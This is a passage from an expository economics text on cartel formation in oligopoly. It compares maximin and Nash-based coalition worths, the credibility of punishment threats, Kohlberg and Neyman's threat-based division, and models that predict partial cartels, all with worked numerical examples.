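The third firm then raises its own margin above 30, because some of the cartel's customers switch to it and it can earn more at a higher price. That sends some buyers back to the cartel, which raises its price again. The margins settle at 38.2 for the cartel and 32.7 for the third firm. The cartel now earns 1,944, and almost half of its gain of 144 comes from the third firm's reaction. In quantity competition, the third firm expands its output instead, and a merger of two equal firms loses money.

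The outsider gains even more than the cartel. Its profit rises by 171, from 900 to 1,071, while each cartel member's profit rises by 72, to 972. A firm may still prefer to let the others collude, but the others now gain by colluding without it.

In *Incentives to form coalitions with Bertrand competition*, Deneckere and Davidson (1985) established these effects for any number of firms with Shubik's demand and equal, constant unit costs. Any merger between groups raises every firm's price and increases the merging groups' total profit. Larger groups charge higher prices than smaller ones, and when a single cartel faces independent outsiders, each outsider earns more than each member. Each member's profit also rises as the cartel grows. In the example, a firm earns 900 alone, 972 in a pair and 1,200 in the full cartel. Equal division is always in the gamma core because any smaller group would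 earn less per member.

Under the same assumptions, Lardon's 2019 article proves the stronger result that the price game is convex with maximin, minimax or gamma worths. In the example, a firm adds 900 on its own, 1,044 when it joins one other firm and 1,656 when it joins two. However, according to *Convexity and the Shapley value in Bertrand oligopoly TU-games*, a price game with unequal costs can, under some conditions, have a non-empty core without being convex.

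### How much the two methods differ

Maximin worths need not be zero when products differ, because some buyers stay with a firm even if its rivals give their products away. In the example, the worst the outsiders can do is charge nothing, assuming prices can't be negative. A lone firm then earns 278 with a margin of 16.7, while each outsider loses 522. A pair can guarantee itself 1,008.

These guarantees shrink as the products become more alike. By Lardon's formula, a lone firm's maximin worth in this market falls to 0 when r reaches 18, and a pair's falls to 0 when r reaches 36.

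The table compares the maximin and Nash worths, and also gives the Nash worths when firms sell the same differentiated products but choose quantities.

| | Maximin, prices | Nash, prices | Nash, quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone firm, rivals separate | 278 | 900 | 1,067 |
| Lone firm, rivals together | 278 | 1,071 | 1,269 |
| Pair | 1,008 | 1,944 | 2,142 |
| Full cartel | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
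| A firm's share in the core (gamma for Nash) | 278 to 2,592 | 900 to 1,656 | 1,067 to 1,458 |

When firms choose prices, the Nash method narrows the range of possible shares by about two thirds. In Lardon's example, r equals 2 and the full cartel earns 12. A firm's share lies between 0.76 and 8.67 under maximin and between 3.36 and 4.95 under gamma. The gamma worths are at least the beta worths, because a cartel in equilibrium earns at least what it can guarantee itself. The example's figures show this, but Lardon's text states the inequality the wrong way round.

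The table also shows that the choice between prices and quantities can decide whether a cartel is stable, even when the products, costs and buyers are the same. Under delta, a firm that leaves alone earns 1,071 in the price game, less than its equal share of 1,200, so the full cartel survives. In the quantity game it earns 1,269. All three firms would need at least that much to stay, which adds up to more than the cartel's total of 3,600, so the core is empty.

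Adding firms eventually empties the delta core of the price game too. Lardon calculates how many firms this takes for different values of r:

| How readily buyers switch (r) | Number of firms from which the delta core is empty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 50 | 13 |

A full cartel can hold more firms together when their products are closer substitutes, because a firm that left would face fiercer competition. With perfect substitutes and equal costs, a firm that leaves makes no profit, regardless of how many firms there are.

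Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström studied the same kind of market in 2003 with a recursive method like Kóczy's, which uses the outsiders' own incentives to work out how they group. According to Lardon, they found that the full cartel is stable only if products are close enough substitutes and there are no more than ten firms. So in large industries, the favourable results for the price game depend heavily on gamma.

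### Is it easier to collude on prices?

In the example, every division in the quantity game's gamma core is also in the price game's gamma core. *On the Coalitional Stability of Monopoly Power* (Lardon, 2017) proves this for any market with up to 25 firms, given Shubik's demand, equal and constant unit costs, and outsiders who act separately. The full cartel earns the same in both games, but every smaller cartel earns more in the quantity game because price competition drives margins lower. Each smaller group therefore needs a larger payoff to stay in the full cartel in the quantity game, so fewer divisions satisfy every group.

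The limit of 25 comes from a numerical check of the profit formulas. With 26 firms, a cartel of 11 can earn more in the price game than in the quantity game if r is about 18. In the quantity game, outsiders expand their output when a cartel raises its prices, and in a large industry the many outsiders can together hurt the cartel more than price competition would.

Lardon gives an example with 50 firms in which neither core contains the other. The full cartel earns 1,250, and a cartel of 41 firms earns 305.4 by choosing prices and 302.4 by choosing quantities. A division that gives those 41 firms 305 in total and the other nine 105 each is stable in the quantity game, but in the price game the 41 firms would leave because they could earn more on their own.

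Unequal costs make the general comparison much harder. Lardon finds the same inclusion in a class of three-firm markets with evenly spaced costs. The inclusion also holds for identical products with costs of 10, 20 and 30, because each firm alone and each pair of firms has a higher gamma worth in the quantity game than in the price game.

Lardon concludes that in most cases firms can collude more easily on prices than on quantities. This is true of forming a cartel when agreements are binding, but not necessarily of keeping firms to an agreement. In the differentiated example, a member earns 1,200 if it complies. If it secretly breaks the agreement, it earns 1,600 by cutting its price in the price game and 1,350 by raising its output in the quantity game.

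Suppose that cheating ends the cartel for good and that all firms then compete separately. A member will keep to an agreement on prices only if it values next year's profit at 57 per cent or more of this year's, compared with 53 per cent for an agreement on quantities. For these products, the price cartel has more stable ways to divide its profit, but it needs slightly more patient members if no court enforces the agreement.

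## Deciding whether the outsiders' threats are believable

A firm considering leaving a cartel has to judge how the other members would respond. The choice between maximin and Nash equilibrium determines whether it should take seriously a threat that would cost those members money to carry out.

### What the threat costs

In the market with equal costs, the other two firms must produce 120 units between them to hold a firm that leaves the cartel to zero profit. They then earn nothing, when they could earn 1,600 in total as a pair or 900 each by acting separately. If the firm that left sells 10 units anyway, it loses 100 and the other two lose 1,200 between them.

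When firms have different unit costs, how much the threat costs the remaining firms depends on who leaves. They have to push the market price down to the leaver's unit cost, which is easier if that cost is high. The table uses the market with unit costs of 10, 20 and 30 and assumes that the two remaining firms stay together.

| Firm that leaves | Output that holds it to zero | Others' profit at that output | Others' profit in Nash equilibrium | Cost of the threat |
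|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 (cost 10) | 120 | −1,200 | 1,111 | 2,311 |
| Firm 2 (cost 20) | 110 | 1,100 | 1,878 | 778 |
| Firm 3 (cost 30) | 100 | 2,000 | 2,178 | 178 |

Firm 3 has reason to worry, because its former partners could shut it out of the market by giving up about 8 per cent of their profit. Firm 1 has much less to fear, since to do the same to firm 1, firms 2 and 3 would have to accept a loss of 1,200 instead of a profit of 1,111. Maximin assigns each of the three firms a worth of zero, so it understates the position of the most efficient firm most.

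Robert Rosenthal objected to worst-case worths in 1971. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, sees no reason why outsiders should behave in such a "bloodthirsty fashion", or why a group should expect them to. If talks between two firms break down, each can surely expect the profit it would earn in ordinary competition, and he calls a prediction of zero profit absurd. Chan considers the threats "hardly credible". Ray and Vohra (1999), in *Endogenous Coalition Structures*, object that a characteristic function built this way assumes away the strategic interactions that make the problem interesting. Chander distinguishes refusing to cooperate from waging war, since under the gamma assumption a leaver may still suffer from what the outsiders do, but the harm is incidental.

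A correct prediction does not by itself justify maximin. For three firms with equal costs, maximin allows a stable full cartel, and so does Ray's own reasoning, in which the two firms left behind choose whether to separate. Ray calls this agreement a coincidence and uses a public good to show that the two methods can give different predictions. Three people each contribute an amount r at a personal cost of r³/3, and everyone benefits from the total. If all three cooperate, each gets 3.46. If one leaves and the other two keep cooperating, the leaver gets 3.50. The other two do keep cooperating, because they get 2.89 each together and only 2.67 each apart, so full cooperation on equal terms breaks down. Under maximin, the leaver would expect the others to contribute nothing, which would leave the leaver with 0.67, so the leaver would stay. The example market with costs of 10, 20 and 30 is similar,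 because the firms left behind also prefer to stay together.

### Pessimism without hostility

A cautious firm can expect little from outsiders without assuming that they want to hurt it. Atay and Trudeau (2026) use this idea to define a group's worth in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*. In problems where outsiders can only get in a group's way, the group's worth is the most it can achieve with what remains after the outsiders have acted first and taken whatever is best for themselves.

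In one of Atay and Trudeau's examples, three people buy units of a good from a shared technology. The first unit costs 0 to produce, the second 1, the third 2, and so on. Person 1 values a first unit at 6 and a second at 3. If the other two buy first, they gain most by taking either four or five units, since the fifth is worth exactly what it costs them. Atay and Trudeau assume they take five, which is worse for person 1, who then pays 5 for the next unit and gains 1. If the other two wanted to hurt person 1, they would keep buying until the next unit cost at least 6, and person 1 would gain nothing.

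In this example, every group smaller than all three people has a maximin worth of zero, so person 1's share in the core can be anything from 0 to the full 34. With self-interested outsiders, the individuals are worth 1, 9 and 11 and the pairs 12, 17 and 24, so person 1's share must lie between 1 and 10. Atay and Trudeau are still slightly pessimistic in how they break ties. If the outsiders always broke ties in the group's favor, person 1 would be worth 2 instead of 1 and person 3 would be worth 13 instead of 11, with the other worths unchanged.

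Their theorems don't cover quantity competition, where each unit an outsider sells lowers the price for everyone. In their model, outsiders restrict what a group can do but don't directly affect its revenue. They acknowledge that direct effects on revenue allow several definitions of a pessimistic worth.

The idea still carries over to the example market with equal costs. Suppose the outsiders commit to their output first and aim only at profit. If they stay together, they sell 60 units whether they ignore the leaver or correctly foresee its reply, and the leaver earns 900. A pair facing one outsider that moves first also earns 900, compared with 1,600 under gamma. But the core is the same as under gamma, because the pair's worth doesn't restrict it in either case. A firm can therefore make the pessimistic assumption that outsiders move first and still reject most of the divisions that maximin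 allows.

### Where the worst case is a fair assumption

Ray would keep characteristic functions for games in which groups don't affect each other, such as trade in goods the traders already own, and for games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. In both cases, outsiders don't have to sacrifice anything to prevent a group from getting more than its worth.

*On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) gives the best-known example in which the total payoff is constant. Each household has a bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. Each bag in a household's yard lowers its payoff by 1. With three households, any two can dump both their bags on the third, which can dump only its one bag on them. A pair is therefore worth −1, a single household −2 and all three together −3. The core is empty because giving each pair at least −1 would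 require a total of at least −1.5, and the total is −3.

The externality here is as strong as in any market, yet the worst case is believable. Two households that want clean yards will dump their garbage on the third even if they bear it no ill will, because every bag must end up in some yard and the total loss is always 3. In an oligopoly the worst case is not believable, except in special cases such as price competition between firms with identical products and equal costs, where a profit-seeking rival leaves a firm no more profit than a hostile one would.

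### Maximin as a lower bound

Defenders of maximin can answer that it never described behaviour. Currarini and Marini explain that the minimisation is a mathematical device for finding the lowest total profit a group could end up with, and that the group need not expect outsiders to act this way.

The maximin worth is a correct lower bound because a group cannot reasonably expect less than it can guarantee itself, whatever it believes about the outsiders. Any division that is stable under another theory of the outsiders is therefore also in the maximin core, and an economist can safely discard the divisions outside it. But the bound rules out few divisions, and with unlimited capacity it rules out only those with negative shares.

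The defence works less well for the Shapley value. When worths fall from their gamma levels to their maximin levels in the market with costs of 10, 20 and 30, firm 1's share falls from 1,797 to 1,200, but firm 3's rises from 714 to 1,200. The total is fixed, so lowering one firm's share must raise another's. Ray makes a related point about objections. A group with a low worth is less able to resist other groups' proposals, which helps those groups. He concludes that low worths cannot be justified as "conservative", because their effects run in both directions along a chain of objections and counterobjections.

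### Binding agreements to punish

A more serious reply starts from the assumption that agreements are binding. If three firms can bind themselves to sell 60 units in total, two of them can presumably bind themselves to sell 120 if the third leaves. A firm that knows about such a contract will stay, so the other two never have to carry out the punishment and it costs them nothing. On this view the critics are inconsistent, since they allow firms to commit to cooperation but not to retaliation.

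In an ordinary cartel agreement, each member wants the others to comply, so someone always has an interest in enforcing it. The contract to flood the market is different, because once a firm has left, neither of the other two wants to enforce it. Both would earn more by cancelling it, and they can do so by mutual consent. To make the threat believable, they would need to involve someone who gains from holding them to it, for example by posting a bond that a third party may keep if they fail to flood the market.

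The leaver can also make commitments. Suppose firm 1 signs a contract to sell 120 units unless the cartel pays it 3,000. If the other two have promised to flood the market rather than pay more than 1,200, the two contracts are incompatible, and the outcome depends on who signed first or who gives way. The maximin calculation of the leaver's worth assumes that the outsiders can commit to any punishment and that the leaver can threaten nothing in return. The calculation of the outsiders' worth reverses these roles.

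Von Neumann and Morgenstern were aware of the weakness. Ray recounts that they conceded that a coalition naturally wants to raise its own payoff, not to lower its opponent's. They argued that the ability to inflict losses puts pressure on an opponent to pay compensation or change its strategy, but admitted that this did not justify the procedure. They wrote that the real justification would have to be the procedure's success in examples.

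They also argued that when players can pay each other freely, every game is in effect constant-sum, because the players will always agree on the plan with the highest total payoff and then divide that total. Ray answers that a group that accepts outsiders' payments in return for coordinating with them is no longer on its own, and a group's worth is supposed to describe the case without such a deal.

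### Punishment in repeated markets

Most real cartels operate without courts, so neither the cartel nor its threats can rest on contracts. Firms that meet in the same market year after year can still make both believable. By the folk theorem, which holds under mild conditions, any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game if players are patient enough. In the example market a firm's minimax payoff is zero, so an equilibrium can leave a firm with almost nothing.

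Firms will carry out a costly punishment today if doing so leaves them better off afterwards. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu worked out the harshest punishments that firms could sustain in this way. His penal codes specify what every firm must do after a violation, and refusing to punish counts as a new violation.

The following code works in the market with equal costs. Normally each firm sells 20 units and earns 1,200 a year. If any firm breaks the agreement, all three sell 60 units the next year, so the price falls to zero and each firm loses 600. The cartel resumes the year after if every firm takes part in the punishment; otherwise the punishment year is repeated.

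Suppose that each firm values next year's profit at a third of this year's. Seen from the start of the punishment, the later cartel profits are worth

1,200 × (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …) = 600.

They cancel the loss of 600, so a firm facing punishment has prospects worth zero. It gains nothing by refusing to take part, because the other two are selling 120 units and its best alternative is to sell nothing, earn nothing and face the same punishment a year later. Breaking the cartel agreement is also unprofitable, since it brings in 1,600 once and then prospects worth zero, while compliance is worth 1,200 + 600 = 1,800.

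Patient firms can make a believable threat to drive profits down to zero, as maximin assumes. The more patient they are, the longer the punishment must last, because they put more weight on the profits that follow it. If they value next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, they have to flood the market for about ten years.

Harsh punishment also helps a cartel. If firms respond to cheating only by competing normally from then on, each earns 900 a year afterwards, and the cartel holds only if firms value next year's profit at 57 per cent or more of this year's. With the harsher code, it holds even if they value next year's profit at only a third of this year's.

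The figure of 900 is the gamma worth of a lone firm, so repeated play can support the gamma worth as well as the maximin worth. Maximin assumes the equilibrium with the most severe punishment, but the folk theorem shows only that a firm *might* end up with zero, not that the firms will coordinate on that equilibrium. Firms may also renegotiate. When the punishment year arrives, all three would prefer to forgive the violation and return to the cartel, and if they expect to do that, the threat isn't believable.

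The punished firm in this example also returns to the cartel, and flooding the market is worthwhile for the others because they will later profit from cooperating with it. A worth, however, is meant to measure what a group earns without the outsiders. Ray accepts that a folk-theorem-style argument might make the threats believable but points out that the economist is then analysing a different game. The worths would have to come from that game, with its assumptions about patience and how quickly firms detect a violation, and not from the one-period formula. Some recorded cartels did start price wars against outsiders, but such a war may be the start of a negotiation and need not hold anyone to zero profit for long.

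### Counting what a threat costs its maker

The positions so far allow outsiders either threats of any size or no threats at all. In a passage that Chander quotes, John Harsanyi expected something in between, with each side in a conflict seeking a compromise between hurting its opponent and limiting its own losses. Chander suggests that the gamma worth captures this compromise. It seems a poor fit, because firms in a Nash equilibrium give no weight to the harm they do to each other.

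A method that John Nash introduced in 1953 for two players fits Harsanyi's description better. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, trace its history and extend it. Each player first declares a threat, which it will carry out if negotiations fail. The players then agree on the plan with the highest total payoff and split the gain over the threat outcome equally. If the highest total is s and the threats would leave the players with π₁ and π₂, then player 1 receives

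s/2 + (π₁ − π₂)/2,

and player 2 receives the rest. Only the difference between the two threat payoffs affects the shares. Player 1 therefore chooses the threat that makes the difference as large as possible, and player 2 the one that makes it as small as possible. A threat that costs its maker 100 and its target 60 makes the maker's share smaller.

Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which player 1 can choose a normal action or a destructive one. The normal action gives the players either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, depending on what player 2 does. The destructive action gives both nothing. The highest total is 6. Player 1's best threat is the destructive action, which makes the difference between their payoffs zero, so each player gets 3. In a variant, the destructive action can lower player 1's payoff by a further 1 if player 2 responds in a particular way. Player 1's share then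 falls to 2.5. The Shapley value based on maximin gives player 1 a share of 3.5 in both versions, because the calculation doesn't include player 1's loss from carrying out the threat.

Lloyd Shapley had noticed this problem in 1953. As Kohlberg and Neyman explain, maximin lets a group use one strategy to maximise its own profit when the economist calculates its worth, and another to minimise its opponents' profit when the economist calculates theirs. In the game of differences, a group has to choose a single strategy and accept its effects on both its own profit and its opponents'.

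### The threats in the example market

Consider two sides in the example market, one with unit cost c and output q and the other with unit cost d and output z. The difference between their profits is

(130 − q − z − c) × q − (130 − q − z − d) × z.

When the brackets are multiplied out, the two terms in q × z cancel, which leaves

[(130 − c) × q − q²] − [(130 − d) × z − z²].

The first bracket depends only on q and is the profit the first side would earn as a monopolist. The second is the same for the other side. Each side therefore threatens to sell its monopoly output as if the other did not exist. (The price stays above zero at these outputs, and neither side can improve the difference by pushing it to zero.)

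With equal costs, each side threatens to sell 60 units, which brings the price down to 10 and leaves both with no profit. Neither threatens to sell more, because one extra unit would create a loss of 1 on every unit sold, and the side that added it would lose 61 while its opponent lost only 60. These 60 units are half of what maximin requires and 1.5 times the 40 units that each of two competing groups sells in a Nash equilibrium.

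Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the profits that firms with costs of 10, 20 and 30 would earn as monopolists:

- M₁ = 60² = 3,600
- M₂ = 55² = 3,025
- M₃ = 50² = 2,500.

If only firms 1 and 2 were in the market, the difference would be 3,600 − 3,025 = 575. Firm 1 would receive (3,600 + 575)/2 = 2,087.50 and firm 2 would receive 1,512.50. Maximin would give each of them 1,800.

Harsanyi extended Nash's method to more players in 1963 with a complicated bargaining scheme, which Kohlberg and Neyman replace with a simple formula. The threat power of a group S, written δ(S), is the largest difference between its own profit and the outsiders' profit that it can guarantee, with the outsiders acting together. For the full cartel it is the whole monopoly profit. In the market with three firms the threat powers are:

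| Group | Best threat against the outsiders | Threat power |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | M₁ − M₂ | 575 |
| Firm 2 | M₂ − M₁ | −575 |
| Firm 3 | M₃ − M₁ | −1,100 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | M₁ − M₃ | 1,100 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | M₁ − M₂ | 575 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | M₂ − M₁ | −575 |
| All three | M₁ | 3,600 |

To find a firm's share, take its threat power alone, the average threat power of the pairs it belongs to, and the threat power of the full cartel, and then average the three numbers:

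- Firm 1: (575 + 837.50 + 3,600)/3 = 1,671
- Firm 2: (−575 + 262.50 + 3,600)/3 = 1,096
- Firm 3: (−1,100 + 0 + 3,600)/3 = 833.

Kohlberg and Neyman also give a version for oligopoly that needs no table. All three firms equally split the 2,500 that even the least efficient could earn as a monopolist, so each gets 833. Firms 1 and 2 split the next 525, and firm 1 keeps the last 575. The same method works for any number of firms.

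This is provably the only rule that meets five conditions. The shares must add up to the highest available total, and players in identical positions must receive the same share. A player that affects nobody and earns nothing must receive nothing. If the players take part in two unrelated games at once, their shares must be the sums of their shares in each. The new condition is that everyone must receive zero if every group's threat power is zero, including that of the full set of players. The rule never gives a player less than its maximin payoff, but it doesn't use that payoff as a forecast.

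### How the divisions compare

The table sets the result beside the Shapley values that follow from the other methods. All of them divide the same 3,600.

| Method | Firm 1 (cost 10) | Firm 2 (cost 20) | Firm 3 (cost 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, unlimited capacity | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Differences in profit | 1,671 | 1,096 | 833 |
| Nash, gamma | 1,797 | 1,089 | 714 |
| Nash, delta | 1,828 | 1,061 | 711 |

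The method of differences rewards low costs, though less strongly than the Nash worths do. Firm 3 receives 119 more than under gamma because the method takes into account the damage it can do. If it fell out with the other two, it would threaten to sell 50 units. The price would be 20, firm 3 would lose 500, and the other two would together earn only 600. In a Nash equilibrium firm 3 would earn 711 and the other two 2,178, so firm 3 would give up 1,211 to cost them 1,578.

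The table also shows that the grouping of the outsiders affects the Shapley value much less than it affects the core. Moving from gamma to delta changes no firm's share by more than 31, but it empties the core. The division based on differences is in the gamma core because it gives every firm and every pair more than it could earn by leaving.

These threats also raise doubts about credibility, though weaker ones. Once talks have failed, firm 3 would rather earn 711 than lose 500, so its threat works only if it has committed itself beforehand. Kohlberg and Neyman accept that a purely competitive analysis would dismiss such threats, but argue that negotiators cannot ignore them. An economist who thinks firms can commit to retaliation therefore has good reason to prefer this method to maximin, because it allows both sides to commit and counts what each would lose by carrying out its threat.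 If firms cannot commit, the Nash worths are the better guide.

The method of differences also assumes that the firms reach an efficient agreement. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this requirement reasonable but cite work by Ray and Vohra and by Maskin as important models without it. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula can show how three firms would divide 3,600, but it cannot predict that two will collude while the third stays out.

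## Predicting cartels that leave some firms out

The core cannot predict partial cartels either, because all the firms together can always earn enough to make every firm better off. If nine of ten firms form a cartel in a market with the same demand and unit cost as the equal-cost example, the cartel and the outsider earn 1,600 each, or 3,200 in total. All ten together could earn 3,600, enough to pay the outsider 1,700 and raise each of the other nine from 178 to 211. An empty core therefore shows that the full cartel is unstable without identifying which smaller cartel will replace it.

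The division in this example pays one firm eight times as much as each of the others, and every firm would like to be that one. If all ten demanded 1,600 each, the cartel would need 16,000. To predict who ends up outside, the economist has to describe how the firms negotiate.

Under maximin, a firm has no reason to stay out of the cartel. Merging never lowers a group's worth, and a firm's worth outside the cartel is the same whether its rivals collude or compete. With unlimited capacity, that outside worth is zero, so the firm will join for any positive share.

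Under Nash worths, a firm does have a reason to stay out of the cartel. Ten separate firms sell about 11 units each at a price of 21. When nine of them merge, they cut their joint output from 98 units to 40, and the price rises to 50. The tenth firm sells at the same price but expands its output from 11 units to 40. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, quote George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger will receive from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

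### How many firms must merge

The outsiders' expansion can also make a merger unprofitable for its members, as it did for two of three equal firms. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds drew attention to this effect in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983), and their analysis leads to a threshold for the size of a profitable cartel.

Suppose that s of n equal firms merge and the rest stay separate. The market then has n − s + 1 groups, each earning 14,400/(n − s + 2)². Before the merger, each firm earned 14,400/(n + 1)². The merger therefore pays if

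14,400 / (n − s + 2)² > s × 14,400 / (n + 1)².

Taking square roots and collecting the terms on one side gives

(√s − 1) × (s + √s − n − 1) > 0.

The first factor is positive for any merger of two or more firms, so the condition is

s + √s > n + 1.

With ten firms, a cartel of eight is too small to gain, because 8 plus its square root, 2.83, is less than 11. A cartel of nine is large enough, because 9 plus its square root, 3, is 12. Equivalently, if L firms stay out, a cartel gains only if it has more than (L + 1)² members. It needs more than four members if one firm stays out, more than nine if two do and more than sixteen if three do.

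Economists usually summarise the result as a rule that a merger must include at least 80 per cent of the firms to be profitable. The threshold is lowest, at 80 per cent, in an industry of five firms, where a merger of four exactly breaks even. It rises to 84 per cent with twenty firms and 91 per cent with a hundred. Currarini and Marini treat 80 per cent as sufficient, but in a cartel of 16 firms out of 20, each member would earn 25, compared with 33 if all the firms were separate.

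The table shows profits in the industry of ten.

| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 119 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 5 | 59 | 294 |
| 8 | 113 | 900 |
| 9 | 178 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 360 | – |

A member of the nine-firm cartel earns about 50% more than it would if all ten firms competed, but only a ninth of what the outsider earns. Whether it stays depends on what it expects the other eight to do if it leaves. It should stay if it expects them to separate too, since it would then earn 119, but leave if it expects them to remain a cartel, since it would then earn 900.

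### Announcing partners

Hart and Kurz's two announcement games represent these two expectations, assuming equal shares in every cartel. Suppose that, under the gamma rule, nine firms list one another and the tenth lists only itself. If one of the nine withdraws, the cartel collapses and that firm's profit falls from 178 to 119. The tenth firm cannot join by changing its own list, and does not want to. The arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

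With ten firms, the gamma game has equilibria with a cartel of nine, a cartel of ten or no cartel at all. The full cartel is an equilibrium because equal shares are in the gamma core. Having no cartel is an equilibrium because no firm can create one by changing its own list.

The nine-firm cartel could also break up if its members changed plans together. If they split into rival groups of four and five, the market would have three groups earning 900 each. Each firm in the group of four would then earn 225 and each firm in the group of five 180, so all nine would gain. This split would not last either. If one firm withdrew from the group of five, that group would dissolve, and the firm would earn 225 instead of 180.

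Under the delta rule, a member of a cartel of s firms in a market with m groups earns 14,400/(s × (m + 1)²). It would earn 14,400/(m + 2)² by leaving while its partners stayed together. With three or more equal firms in the market, leaving always pays, however the other firms are grouped. The delta game therefore predicts no collusion, even though every firm would earn more in the full cartel.

### Taking turns

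In Francis Bloch's 1996 game, firms move in sequence. As Currarini and Marini describe it, the first firm proposes a cartel, and the firms it names accept or reject in turn. A firm that rejects makes the next proposal. If all the named firms accept, the cartel forms permanently and the remaining firms continue the game without its members. A firm can also propose a cartel of one, which commits it to staying out.

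With ten firms, the first firm stays out. If the second also stayed out, the other eight would earn 113 each by merging, so they would separate and all ten would earn 119. The second firm therefore proposes a cartel of the remaining nine, where it earns 178. The others accept for the same reason, and the first firm earns 1,600. In general, firms stay out as long as the firms after them will still find it worthwhile to merge.

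Bloch fixes the division of profit in advance. In the bargaining game that Ray and Vohra published in 1999, a proposer also offers each partner a payment. The prediction for equal firms is essentially the same. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, states that the outcome is one cartel and L lone firms, where L is the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that satisfies

n − L < (L + 2)² + 1.

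This formula follows from the profitable-merger threshold. Suppose L firms have already left and another is considering leaving. If at least (L + 2)² firms would remain, they can merge without loss even with L + 1 outsiders. The firm can expect them to do so, so it leaves. If fewer would remain, its departure would end the cartel, so it stays.

| Firms in the industry | Predicted cartel |
|---|---|
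| 2 to 4 | All firms |
| 5 to 10 | All but one |
| 11 to 18 | All but two |
| 19 to 28 | All but three |

Both procedures assume, as Maskin did and Chander did not, that a firm cannot return to the talks once it has declared itself independent.

### Agreements that can only break up

*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) instead starts with all the firms in one coalition. Any group may leave to form its own coalition, and coalitions may split again, but firms that have separated can never reunite. A group deciding whether to leave considers which coalitions will remain once the splitting stops. The arrangement in which every firm is on its own is stable by definition, because nothing is left to split, and the economist works back from there to larger coalitions.

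With three equal firms, the result is the same as under Kóczy's method. If one firm left the cartel, the other two would separate, so the full cartel holds.

If one of five firms leaves the full cartel, the other four earn most as two rival pairs. These pairs are stable. If a firm left its partner, the other pair would split too, and the profit of the firm that left would fall from 450 to 400. The first firm to leave the full cartel can therefore expect 900, more than its equal share of 720, so the full cartel fails.

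The bargaining game predicts a cartel of four and one outsider in the same market. Its prediction differs because, in this game, a pair cannot dissolve once it has formed. After one pair forms, the last two firms would rather stay separate and earn 576 each than form a second pair and earn 450 each. This would leave the first pair with 288 per member. The four firms foresee this and form a single cartel instead.

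Ray and Vohra carry out the calculation for up to nine firms. The full cartel can hold with three or four firms, fails with five to eight, and can hold again with nine. Currarini and Marini wrongly list five among the cases where it holds. The pattern is irregular because the full cartel is safest when most smaller arrangements are unstable, since a firm that leaves can then expect a general collapse. One stable arrangement between the full cartel and that collapse can be enough to make leaving attractive.

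The procedure is hard to use for prediction because adding a ninth firm can make full collusion possible again, so an economist who miscounts the firms by one may reach the opposite conclusion. The prediction also depends on the ban on reuniting, since the five firms in the example would earn 3,600 in one cartel but only 2,700 as two pairs and a lone firm.

### Internal and external stability

Another approach is to set aside negotiations and check only whether any single firm would want to join or leave the cartel. D'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. In both cases the firm accounts for how its move would change the price, while no other firm joins or leaves.

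If all groups choose quantities at the same time, the test gives the same answer as the delta game, and no cartel survives among three or more equal firms. The 1983 article instead studies a market in which the cartel leads on price. The outsiders take that price as given and produce until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The cartel knows how they will respond and chooses the price that maximises its profit on the remaining demand.

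Here a larger cartel always earns more per member, so small cartels don't lose money, unlike in simultaneous quantity competition. Outsiders still earn more than members because they can sell as much as they like at the cartel's price.

With a finite number of equal firms, a stable cartel always exists. The proof begins with a cartel of one firm, which gains by setting the price. If no outsider wants to join, this cartel is stable. If one does, a cartel of two is internally stable, because the second firm prefers membership to being outside a cartel of one. Repeating the argument leads either to a size at which no other firm wants to join or to the full cartel, which has no outsiders.

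d’Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, work out an example in which each firm's total cost is half the square of its output and demand grows in proportion to the number of firms. If a cartel contains a fraction f of the firms, profits are proportional to

- 1 / (2 × (4 − f²)) for a member
- 2 / (4 − f²)² for an outsider.

The table applies these formulas to ten firms when buyers want 10 × (100 − price) units.

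| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,250 |
| 2 | 1,263 | 1,275 |
| 3 | 1,279 | 1,308 |
| 4 | 1,302 | 1,356 |
| 10 | 1,667 | – |

A cartel of three is stable. A member that left would earn 1,275 instead of 1,279, and an outsider that joined would earn 1,302 instead of 1,308. A third firm would join a cartel of two, and one firm would leave a cartel of four. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz prove that three is the only stable size in this example for any industry of three or more firms. Because the cartel stays at three firms, its effect on profits disappears as the industry grows.

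The number three is not a general result. In the published discussion of the 1986 paper, Reinhard Selten asked why the size of the industry made no difference, and d'Aspremont replied that there was no reason to expect this in general. The same test gives a much larger cartel if the cartel commits to its output before the outsiders choose theirs. By Currarini and Marini's formulas for the example market with ten firms, each member of such a cartel of s firms earns 3,600/(s × (11 − s)), and each outsider earns 3,600/(11 − s)². Six firms form a stable cartel, earning 120 each while the four outsiders earn 144 each. The members gain almost nothing, since each would earn 119 if all ten firms chose their outputs separately and at the same time.

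Avner Shaked objected in the same discussion that the test ignores moves by groups. All ten firms would earn more in a full cartel than in either stable arrangement. In the price example, the seven outsiders would each gain about 360 if they all joined the cartel together. The test finds arrangements that no firm would gain by changing alone, but firms that can negotiate as a group may be able to form a larger cartel.

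### One firm with a cost advantage

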